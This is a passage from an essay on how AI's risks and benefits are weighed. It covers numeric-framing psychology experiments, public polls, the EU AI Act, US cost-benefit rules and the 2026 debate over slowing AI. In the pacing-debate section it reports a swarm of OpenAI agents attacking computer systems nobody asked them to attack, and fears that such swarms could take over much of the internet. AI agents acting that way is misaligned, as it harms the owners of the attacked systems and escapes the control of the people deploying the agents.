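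Safety funders could still support an estimate of AI's benefits, since any decision about delaying AI depends partly on what would be lost by waiting. The second fund includes "flourishing" in both its name and its purpose, and Tallinn's priorities include AI for healthcare. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has made curing diseases one of its three main programmes. But these are plans to produce benefits, and a foundation can fund medical research without asking how much of the progress would have happened anyway. There is also no public record of safety funders rejecting a proposal to estimate AI's benefits, so few researchers may have asked. Funders who accept Bostrom's argument would have little reason to invite such proposals.

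## Does putting a number on only one side change what people prefer?

If researchers keep publishing probabilities of catastrophe while optimists describe AI's benefits in essays, anyone weighing the risks against the benefits will have to compare a number with a description. Psychologists have studied how people make such comparisons, though with hotels, charities and job candidates rather than AI.

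### Quantification fixation

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) report 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 people. Participants typically chose between two options, each better than the other on one attribute. The researchers randomly assigned one attribute to appear as a number and the other as words or a picture. Participants tended to favour the option that was better on the numbered attribute, which the researchers call quantification fixation.

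In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a $100-a-night hotel rated 3 and a $400-a-night hotel rated 5. Half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. The other half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. Among people who saw numeric prices, 33.0% chose the more expensive hotel, compared with 51.6% of those who saw numeric ratings.

A row of cash symbols is vague, so the two halves may not have had the same information. A later experiment removed that doubt by giving people a key showing that a score of 5 meant "excellent" and 3 meant "moderate". They chose between two places to hold a conference, one with better transport connections and the other more sustainable. People still chose the better-connected place more often when the connection scores were numeric (78.0%) than when the sustainability scores were (60.8%).

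In another experiment, where neither side had an advantage, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% chance of advancing in the company and a 70% chance of staying. The other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. Some people saw phrases such as "almost certain" instead of some or all of the percentages, again with a key.

| What appeared as a number | Share who promoted the engineer more likely to advance |
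|---|---|
| Both chances | 27.9% |
| Neither chance | 32.7% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

People made similar choices whether both sides had numbers or neither did, and the difference could be due to chance. When only one side had a number, their choices shifted in whichever direction that number favoured. If the same happens with AI, removing the probabilities of catastrophe would correct the distortion about as well as adding estimates of the benefits, but it would leave people less informed.

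The effect also appeared when people had money at stake. In one experiment, participants hired one of two real workers and earned a bonus based on that worker's score in a trivia quiz. They could see how each worker had done in a maths game and an angle-judging game, and the maths result was the better predictor of the quiz score. When only the angle result was shown as a number, more people hired the wrong worker, and participants earned 6% less on average.

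Chang and colleagues also asked 701 people, in person, which of two environmental charities should receive a real $1 donation. One charity scored better on finances and the other on culture. People chose the one with better finances 56.7% of the time when the finance scores were given as numbers, and 41.4% of the time when the culture scores were given as numbers instead. The gap was about twice as large in a nationally representative sample of 602 American adults (56.0% compared with 25.9%). A repeat of the test through Facebook and Instagram ads recruited only 236 of the planned 1,000 people and found a gap of about 13 points, which could be due to chance.

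### What weakens the effect

The researchers think numbers have this influence because they are easy to compare. People can quickly see that 75 out of 100 is three times 25 out of 100, but comparing "good" with "fair" takes more thought.

Chang and colleagues tested this with a choice between two proposals for a public park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. One quality was scored in numbers and the other in bar graphs. With easy scores such as 75/100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park when benefit was in numbers, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. When the researchers replaced 75/100 and 25/100 with the equivalent fractions 51/68 and 23/92, the shares became 72.7% and 78.4%. They describe this as a weaker effect, but it is a small reversal, because people were now slightly less likely to choose the option with the better number. Perhaps the bar graphs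 had become easier to compare than the numbers.

The effect was stronger in people who said they were comfortable with numbers, but scores on a short test of numerical skill made no clear difference. The researchers also ruled out some other explanations. When choosing between restaurants, people didn't consider cost more important just because it appeared as a number. The effect also persisted when a restaurant's price was given as "$25 to $45" instead of "$35", so putting a range around an extinction probability might not stop people from giving it too much weight.

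No independent team seems to have published a repeat of these experiments, and large replication projects in the social sciences have confirmed only about half of the findings they tested. This finding is more likely to hold up than most because it comes from large samples and has appeared in many different settings, but the same four researchers ran all the experiments.

In 1998 the psychologist Christopher Hsee found a related effect. People who see only one option judge it by whatever comparison comes easily. Hsee's participants thought a $45 scarf was a more generous gift than a $55 coat, because $45 is a lot for a scarf and $55 is not much for a coat. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025), a talk at a psychology conference, describes a repeat of three of Hsee's studies with 403 people. The effect appeared in all three, though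 in two it was smaller than in the original.

### Why AI may be different

Chang and colleagues gave everyone the same information in different forms, but much of the information about AI's benefits doesn't exist in any form. For example, nobody has worked out what number Altman's "enormous" would correspond to. Someone who gives AI's benefits less weight because of this might be making a mistake, or might reasonably be discounting a vague promise.

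In the main experiments, the numbers showed a difference between two options, such as $100 and $400. A p(doom) is usually a single figure, with no second figure for the risk under another policy. That may not matter much, because the effect also appeared in an extra experiment where each person saw only one hotel and decided whether to book it. But it's also unclear which way a number would push people. A small number can be reassuring, so a person who reads that AI "could kill everyone" may worry more than one who reads that the chance is 0.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute changed the public's median estimate of extinction risk about 600,000-fold by changing only the format of the question, so the same risk could seem large or negligible depending on how a newspaper writes it.

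The experiments also used familiar, low-stakes choices, and none of the main experiments involved deaths or tiny probabilities. Chang and colleagues suspect that the effect could disappear or reverse in moral decisions, where people may find it distasteful to rely on numbers. Trading a chance of human extinction for higher incomes is probably such a decision. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgments can also fully reverse depending on how people are asked, so a study of AI might get different results from people who choose between policies and people who rate them one by one.

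Besides, AI's benefits often come with numbers too. McKinsey's estimate of $4.4 trillion a year and the British government's of £45 billion are easy to repeat, however weak the evidence behind them. Someone who mostly reads business news may see figures for the gains and only vague warnings about the dangers. Quantification fixation would then make that person too keen on AI.

Based on the study, Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* advises people who can't put a number on one side of a choice to stress how large that side is. Amodei and Altman already do this for AI's benefits, but Chang and colleagues didn't test whether it works.

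### How benefits change the perceived risk

Better estimates of AI's benefits might also change how dangerous people think AI is. In 2000 the psychologist Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who read that a technology's benefits were high, with no mention of its risks, often judged it to be less risky, and people who read that its risks were high often judged its benefits to be smaller. Emir Efendić and colleagues later repeated the experiment and found the same pattern.

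The usual explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people judge both risk and benefit partly from one general feeling about a thing. If they like it, they expect more good and less harm from it. In a related experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave people less time to judge technologies, and the link between high benefit and low risk became stronger.

The affect heuristic would be especially misleading for AI, because AI's benefits and dangers may well increase together. A system that could do decades of medical research in a few years would probably also be harder to control than a weaker one. Someone who reads that AI will cure most diseases should therefore expect more danger, if anything, but the heuristic would make them expect less. A high p(doom) could also make people doubt the medical benefits, even though it contains no information about what AI would do if it went well.

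Information about a good future can also make extinction seem worse. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people thought the difference between the first two was greater than the difference between the last two. But when the researchers told participants that humanity would have a very long and extremely good future if it survived, most thought the opposite. A careful account of AI's benefits might therefore leave some people less worried about the probability of extinction and more worried about what it would destroy. Nobody knows which change would affect their views about AI policy more.

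### Messages about extinction

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published the most relevant experiments on messages about AI. They showed about 10,800 people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they saw. This counts against the objection, relayed by Scientific American, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. But the experiments varied the subject of the headlines, not whether they contained numbers.

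A less controlled study looked at people who heard the argument at much greater length. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%.

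The median's rise from 50% to 70% looks larger than the change in most people's opinions. Respondents chose among seven ranges, and those two figures are the midpoints of the 40–60% range and the next one up. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

The 15 people who knew a little about the subject changed their minds most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten who considered themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The share of people who were very or completely confident in their answer also rose, from 17% to 28%.

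The study had no control group, such as people who answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject. Some of the audience may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a speaker argue for a high one and knew he wanted to persuade them. The event was also about whether AI is dangerous, so the study can't show how an hour on both risks and benefits would have affected people. Since everyone heard the same arguments, the study also can't separate the effect of any number from that of the stories and reasoning around it.

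### What the polls show

Polls in the autumn of 2026 found Americans wary of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults for the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In it, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly", but 54% of Republicans also said this.

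Because the wording of a question can change such results, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys. Fewer people give a positive answer when a survey offers a neutral option, but all five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In its most lopsided example, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

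These results don't prove that one-sided numbers distort opinion, because the polls record what people think and not whether they have ever seen a p(doom). People also have plenty of other reasons to dislike AI. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly eight in ten American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and that only 27% trust businesses to use it responsibly. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

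The timing of the change in opinion doesn't settle the matter either. Pew Research Center has asked the same question every year since 2021:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

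Almost all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023. In that period OpenAI released ChatGPT, company leaders signed a statement about extinction, and newspapers wrote far more about AI than before. Any of these could have caused the increase. Concern has hardly changed since, although new estimates of the chance of catastrophe have kept appearing. This is evidence against the idea that each new number makes the public more worried, but it is weak, because the people most open to persuasion may have already changed their minds in 2023.

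Many people worry about AI while expecting a lot from it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found both views in the same survey, so the worry can't come only from a lack of interest in AI's benefits. Views in other countries are often more positive. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Yet *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tended to be more afraid of what it would do in future. Those countries also differ in their wages, politics and news coverage, so the pattern has many possible causes.

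One experiment did give people both sides. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Before each set of questions, respondents read a balanced description of how AI could help and harm people in the workplace, policing or war. They then chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating it. Proposals that put safety first were chosen 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference was strongest among people who thought AI was risky. The difference was in the same direction in all seven countries, though in China it could have been due to chance.

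This makes it less likely that people favour safety only because nobody has told them about the benefits. But a short description may do little to offset years of news. Lundgren and Tallberg also didn't vary whether the risks or benefits had numbers attached.

### An experiment that could tell

Researchers could test for quantification fixation in AI policy by adapting the experiment with the software engineers. They could ask people whether to delay advanced AI by a year for safety tests. Everyone would learn that the delay makes extinction less likely, and also that it postpones treatments that would have saved lives. A key would show that a "moderate" fall in risk means one percentage point and that a "moderate" loss means 20 million lives. These figures are invented, and chance would decide who saw which version:

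| Group | Fall in extinction risk | Lives lost because of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 percentage point | 20 million |
| B | Moderate | Moderate |
| C | 1 percentage point | Moderate |
| D | Moderate | 20 million |

If quantification fixation applies to AI, support for the delay should be highest in group C and lowest in group D, with A and B in between. If all four groups give similar answers, the format of the information probably matters little for this decision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each, or 6,400 in total, which is less than half as many as Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

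Comparing the four groups would show whether format matters when the information is the same. To test something closer to the present situation, the researchers could show a fifth group the one-point fall in risk and tell it that nobody has estimated how many people would die because of the delay. The difference between this group and group A would show the effect of a missing estimate. That effect would depend on the number group A saw, so the researchers should try several. People might be more willing to delay AI after seeing a figure of 7,500 lives than after seeing no figure, and much less willing after seeing one of 62 million.

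The researchers should also ask everyone how likely they think extinction is, both before and after reading. If people who see a large benefit lower their estimate of the risk, they are probably relying on the affect heuristic. A second survey a month later would show whether these effects last, which matters because people usually form their views on AI over years.

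## Do laws and official reports weigh AI's risks and benefits unevenly?

Governments publish the reasons for many of their decisions, so anyone can check whether they assess AI's risks more carefully than its benefits. Some official documents cover only risk, but few of these contain a probability of catastrophe. The figures officials use most are the cost of complying with a rule and the economic growth they hope AI will bring.

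### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. In *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk without assessing public benefit*, Prainsack and Forgó (2024) criticize the Act for focusing on risk and ignoring benefits. They think this could hold back new technology and still fail to protect the public.

The Act sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and puts strict requirements on a longer list of "high-risk" ones. Software that decides which emergency patients to treat first is on that list, and its maker has the same duties however many lives the software saves.

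The EU's AI Act does classify AI by its risks, as critics say, but it also takes some account of benefits. Before the European Commission adds a new use to the high-risk list, it must consider how large and how likely the benefits of that use are. Medical software must also comply with the EU's law on medical devices, which requires that a device's benefits to patients outweigh its risks.

The Commission published an impact assessment with its first draft in 2021, and the best-known figures in it are costs. For a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these are 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission described what the rules would prevent mostly in words.

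The Act therefore focuses on risks without measuring them. Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* that the dangers it addresses are mainly human rights violations, which are hard to quantify. They also find that the Commission disregarded evidence from its own public consultations on several points, including whether a single law should cover every industry.

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the aim of the EU's AI Act as a proportionate balance between AI's benefits and protection from its dangers. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, cited this study when it said that key provisions of the Act don't follow a genuine risk-based approach and urged other countries not to copy them without careful thought. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, calls the Act a "realpolitik compromise" between fundamental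 rights and the benefits people expect from AI.

Worries about competitiveness have since put pressure on that compromise. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, as part of a package that it said would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure doesn't include AI's benefits to Europeans or the harms the rules would prevent. Campaigners then fought amendments that would remove medical AI from the core high-risk rules. Supporters of the amendments claimed they would help innovation, but Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that they would scatter the requirements across several laws and delay innovation.

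### Reports on risks, reports on both, and plans for growth

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads, grew out of a 2023 summit on AI safety and deliberately focuses on AI's risks rather than its benefits. The 2026 edition covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. It doesn't estimate how many lives AI might save, but it doesn't settle on a probability of catastrophe either. It reviews the evidence for each danger and describes how much experts disagree about the risk of losing control of AI.

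Other international bodies cover both benefits and risks. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) lists ten benefits, such as faster scientific progress, and ten risks, such as more sophisticated cyberattacks. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and asked it to assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks. Covering both is fairer than leaving the benefits out, but a list of ten items on each side can't show whether the benefits outweigh the risks, because a cure for cancer and a slightly better weather forecast would each count as one item.

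National growth strategies, by contrast, emphasize AI's benefits. When the British government announced its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, it said that AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year to the country over a decade. (This is a different figure from the £45 billion of possible savings in public services.) That was a best case, because it assumed that Britain fully embraces AI and that productivity grows by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year faster as a result, more than twice the top of the OECD's range of 0.25 to 0.6 points.

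A government can address AI's risks in one document and its benefits in another. HealthAI's *Harnessing AI for Health and Economic Competitiveness* (2026) examines the AI Act, which focuses on risk, alongside the EU's plans for growth, which include an AI Continent Action Plan and an Apply AI Strategy. Anyone who reads only the Act or only the plans will get a one-sided view of the EU's priorities. The main weakness is that the risks and benefits in these documents are rarely weighed in a single calculation.

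### How American regulators treat what they can't count

Circular A-4, from the White House budget office, tells US federal agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of a new regulation. The version in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration issued a new one in November 2023, but in *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the old one.

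The change matters most for effects in the distant future. Both versions discount these, counting a dollar of future benefit as less than a dollar today. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, notes that the 2023 draft proposed a rate of 1.7% a year, while the 2003 circular uses 3% and 7%. A benefit worth $1 billion in 50 years counts as $430 million today at 1.7%, $228 million at 3% and only $34 million at 7%. The old version therefore gives less weight to a disaster or a medical breakthrough in the 2070s, but barely reduces the costs companies would pay next year.

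Agencies should express every effect in dollars if they can. If they can't, and the effect is important, the circular tells them to carry out a break-even analysis, which works out how large the unknown benefit must be for the rule to be worth its cost:

break-even value = costs − benefits already counted

Suppose a pollution rule costs $500 million a year and has $300 million a year in benefits that the agency can count. To justify the rule, the remaining benefits must be worth at least $200 million a year. If they consist of lives saved, at $10 million each, the rule has to save at least 20 more lives a year. The agency may not know whether the true number is 50 or 500, but either would justify the rule.

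The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who under President Obama ran the office that reviews federal regulations, wants agencies to rely on this method when they lack information. They would quantify what they can, acknowledge which effects they can't quantify, and use the break-even value to decide.

A similar analysis of an AI safety rule would put AI's benefits on the cost side, as gains that people lose or have to wait for. Suppose a rule requires safety tests that cost companies $2 billion a year. The 2003 circular focuses on effects on US residents, so extinction would count as the loss of 340 million lives, or $3.4 quadrillion at $10 million per life. To break even, the tests must cut the yearly chance of extinction by about six in ten million. If they also slow AI down enough to cost Americans another $300 billion a year, roughly 1% of GDP, the required cut rises to about nine in 100,000.

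Counting the lost gains makes the requirement about 150 times as strict, but both thresholds are tiny. Someone who believes testing reduces the risk even slightly would approve almost any testing rule, while someone who thinks the risk is negligible would reject them all. Nobody can show whether a test cuts the chance of extinction by nine in 100,000 or nine in a billion. By contrast, break-even analysis works well for pollution because scientists know roughly how many people pollution kills.

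No agency seems to have published such an analysis for a safety rule on the most advanced AI. The circular also applies only to regulations that federal agencies write, so Congress and the states can pass AI laws without an analysis.

### What missing benefits did to environmental rules

For decades, environmental regulators have had better figures for the costs of their rules than for the benefits. They can look up the price of a smokestack filter, but it is much harder to put a value on the illnesses and wildlife damage it prevents.

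*The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) examined 45 cost-benefit analyses that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) carried out for major rules between 2002 and 2015. In 36 of them, the agency left out benefits that it called important, significant or substantial, because it lacked data. Thirteen of the rules aimed to reduce hazardous air pollutants, but the EPA put no dollar value on that reduction in any of them. Nearly all the benefits it counted for these rules came from reducing soot, which the equipment used to control the hazardous pollutants also removed.

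For a 2011 rule on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants, the EPA put a value on only one health benefit of reducing them. That benefit was preventing IQ loss in children whose mothers, while pregnant, ate fish caught recreationally in US waters. The estimate left out store-bought fish, which account for most of the mercury pregnant women take in.

Such gaps usually come from missing evidence rather than a principled refusal to value health in dollars. Sinden notes that Masur and Posner's *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016) traced more than 74% of the gaps they studied to factual uncertainty.

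There is less evidence about how the gaps affected decisions. Sunstein has written that an agency is unlikely to go ahead with a rule if the benefits it can express in dollars are smaller than the costs. This is a former official's judgment, not a measurement, but it fits the instructions agencies receive. Although Circular A-4 warns that a comparison can mislead when important benefits are missing, Sinden points out that the EPA's guidelines told analysts to subtract costs from benefits even then. A rule on toxic chemicals that doesn't also reduce soot could therefore look like a waste of money.

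Once officials publish a total, readers can also forget what it omits. In 2014 the White House reported that federal regulation during Obama's first term had net benefits of $200 billion a year. The warning that this figure was incomplete came several pages later.

In January 2026 the EPA greatly widened the imbalance by choosing to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing soot and ozone, while still estimating what rules cost companies. Its stated reason was that the old figures gave the public "false precision and confidence" (quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). The change came with a rule on gas turbines that weakened limits on air pollution (GBH, *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, 2026).

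Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the costs are uncertain too, and that the EPA devoted only six lines to that uncertainty. To show how much the new method leaves out, they cite the agency's 2024 estimate that a stricter limit on soot would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Hubbell used to lead the EPA team that developed its software for estimating such benefits, so he is partly defending his own work. But the software also produced ranges, which weakens the charge of false precision.

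An EPA spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that "not monetizing does not equal not considering" (*Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*). That is true, and the law forbids the agency from considering costs at all when it sets national air quality standards. We also can't conclude that the missing figures caused the weaker turbine rule, because an administration that already wanted weaker rules would have had a reason to drop them.

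The EPA's objection to its old figures resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction probabilities, which is that a precise number can hide how little anyone knows. The problem is applying this objection to only one side. A regulator who treated AI this way would count what safety tests cost companies but leave out both the catastrophe the tests might prevent and the cures they might delay. This would favour weaker rules, although people who complain that AI's benefits go uncounted usually fear stricter ones.

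### The pacing debate of 2026

Amodei's campaign to slow down AI shows how a prominent company makes the same kind of decision. In his September essay, Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither reason was a new estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

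In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) doesn't treat the danger as a fixed probability, like a roll of the dice, because he thinks the choices of developers and governments change it. That is a fair objection to a p(doom) that doesn't mention policy, but he could still have estimated the risk with and without his proposals.

He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. He would also limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI, and let the government block any model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports that power but expects arguments over how to use it, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor. People who think a model could cure cancer would presumably also accept more risk from it than from one that makes better advertisements. A regulator would therefore need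 some view of the benefits, even if the law required it to assess only the risk.

Anthropic had already decided on its own to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was judging the delay by the lead Anthropic would lose over competitors rather than by how much later treatments would reach patients.

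Forecasters quickly worked out how much time such measures would gain. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the six-week delay and a proposed waiting period between finishing a model and using it for AI research. Gould and Bostock used the group's model to study how the waiting period would affect when artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026).

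| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

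The pretraining delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic is moving many researchers from making models more capable to making them safer, which the estimate of two to three days doesn't include.

None of these forecasters seems to have estimated what people would lose by waiting. For a delay of two to three days, such an estimate hardly matters. Even if AI were about to end all deaths, at most 510,000 people would die because of the delay, and cutting the risk of extinction by 0.006 percentage points would offset those deaths. Anthropic could therefore reasonably go ahead with six weeks of security work without a careful benefit estimate if it thought the work would help even slightly.

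A 126-day delay is harder to judge without such an estimate, because it could lead to up to 21 million deaths and the break-even value could be as high as 0.27 percentage points.

The table doesn't include a reduction in risk either. Gould and Bostock say their waiting periods would fall short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, and they leave open whether a year or two would be enough. The most careful numbers in this debate therefore measure time. To use them to argue for or against a delay, somebody would have to estimate how much safer each extra month makes people and what they lose by waiting.

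### American state laws

In 2024, California came close to enacting a much stricter AI law, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against disasters such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that any approach must follow empirical evidence and science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares his reasons with a letter from members of Congress who also opposed the bill. The members wrote that there was little scientific evidence of such harm and worried about American competitiveness. The survey of 2,778 AI researchers had been public for months by then, but its median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction did not prevent the veto.

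In 2025 Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act also uses deaths and dollars to define the harms it covers. These thresholds determine which disasters the laws cover and aren't estimates of how likely those disasters are.

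Neither law seems to have come with an estimate of how much it would reduce the chance of such a disaster, or of the benefits Californians or New Yorkers might lose. SB 53's opening findings mention benefits, including advances in medicine and wildfire forecasting, but don't quantify them. The missing estimates matter less than they would for a ban or a pause, because publishing a safety plan costs a large company little and hardly delays any medical treatments. Even a small gain in safety would therefore justify it.

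### What has moved the rules

Probabilities of catastrophe seem to have had little direct influence on AI law. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but it sets no probability of catastrophe at which its rules become stricter. California's governor rejected a bill on the grounds that nobody had observed the harms it addressed. Amodei started calling for slower progress after an incident and a period of faster progress. Concerns about competition also explain a good deal of AI policy, since people cited them to argue for relaxing the EU's rules and against California's SB 1047.

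Casper and colleagues suspect that industry influence makes governments underrate AI's risks. They cite an analysis of 100 prominent machine-learning papers, which found that the papers' stated values were mostly about how well systems perform and rarely about users' rights or ethics. They infer from this that researchers tend to produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms. They also found that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies.

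Casper and colleagues argue more broadly that demanding evidence favours whatever is easy to measure. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes made engineers less cautious. AI could follow the same pattern, since people can measure its benefits every year but can measure a disaster only after it happens. The comparison doesn't show how likely a disaster is, because a safe technology would also have a long record of success. Casper and colleagues also mention tobacco companies, which called for more research to delay regulation. That example is better evidence of why companies might ask for more research than of how dangerous AI is.

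The extinction estimates may still have had an indirect effect, by persuading donors to fund groups that campaign for AI laws or by making politicians willing to discuss a subject that once sounded like science fiction. Lawmakers agreed on the EU's special rules for the most powerful models in December 2023, the same year company leaders signed their statement on extinction. But that statement contained no probability, and ChatGPT had appeared only a year before that agreement. Nobody can separate these influences using the text of the laws alone, without interviews with the people who drafted them or records of which arguments changed legislators' votes.
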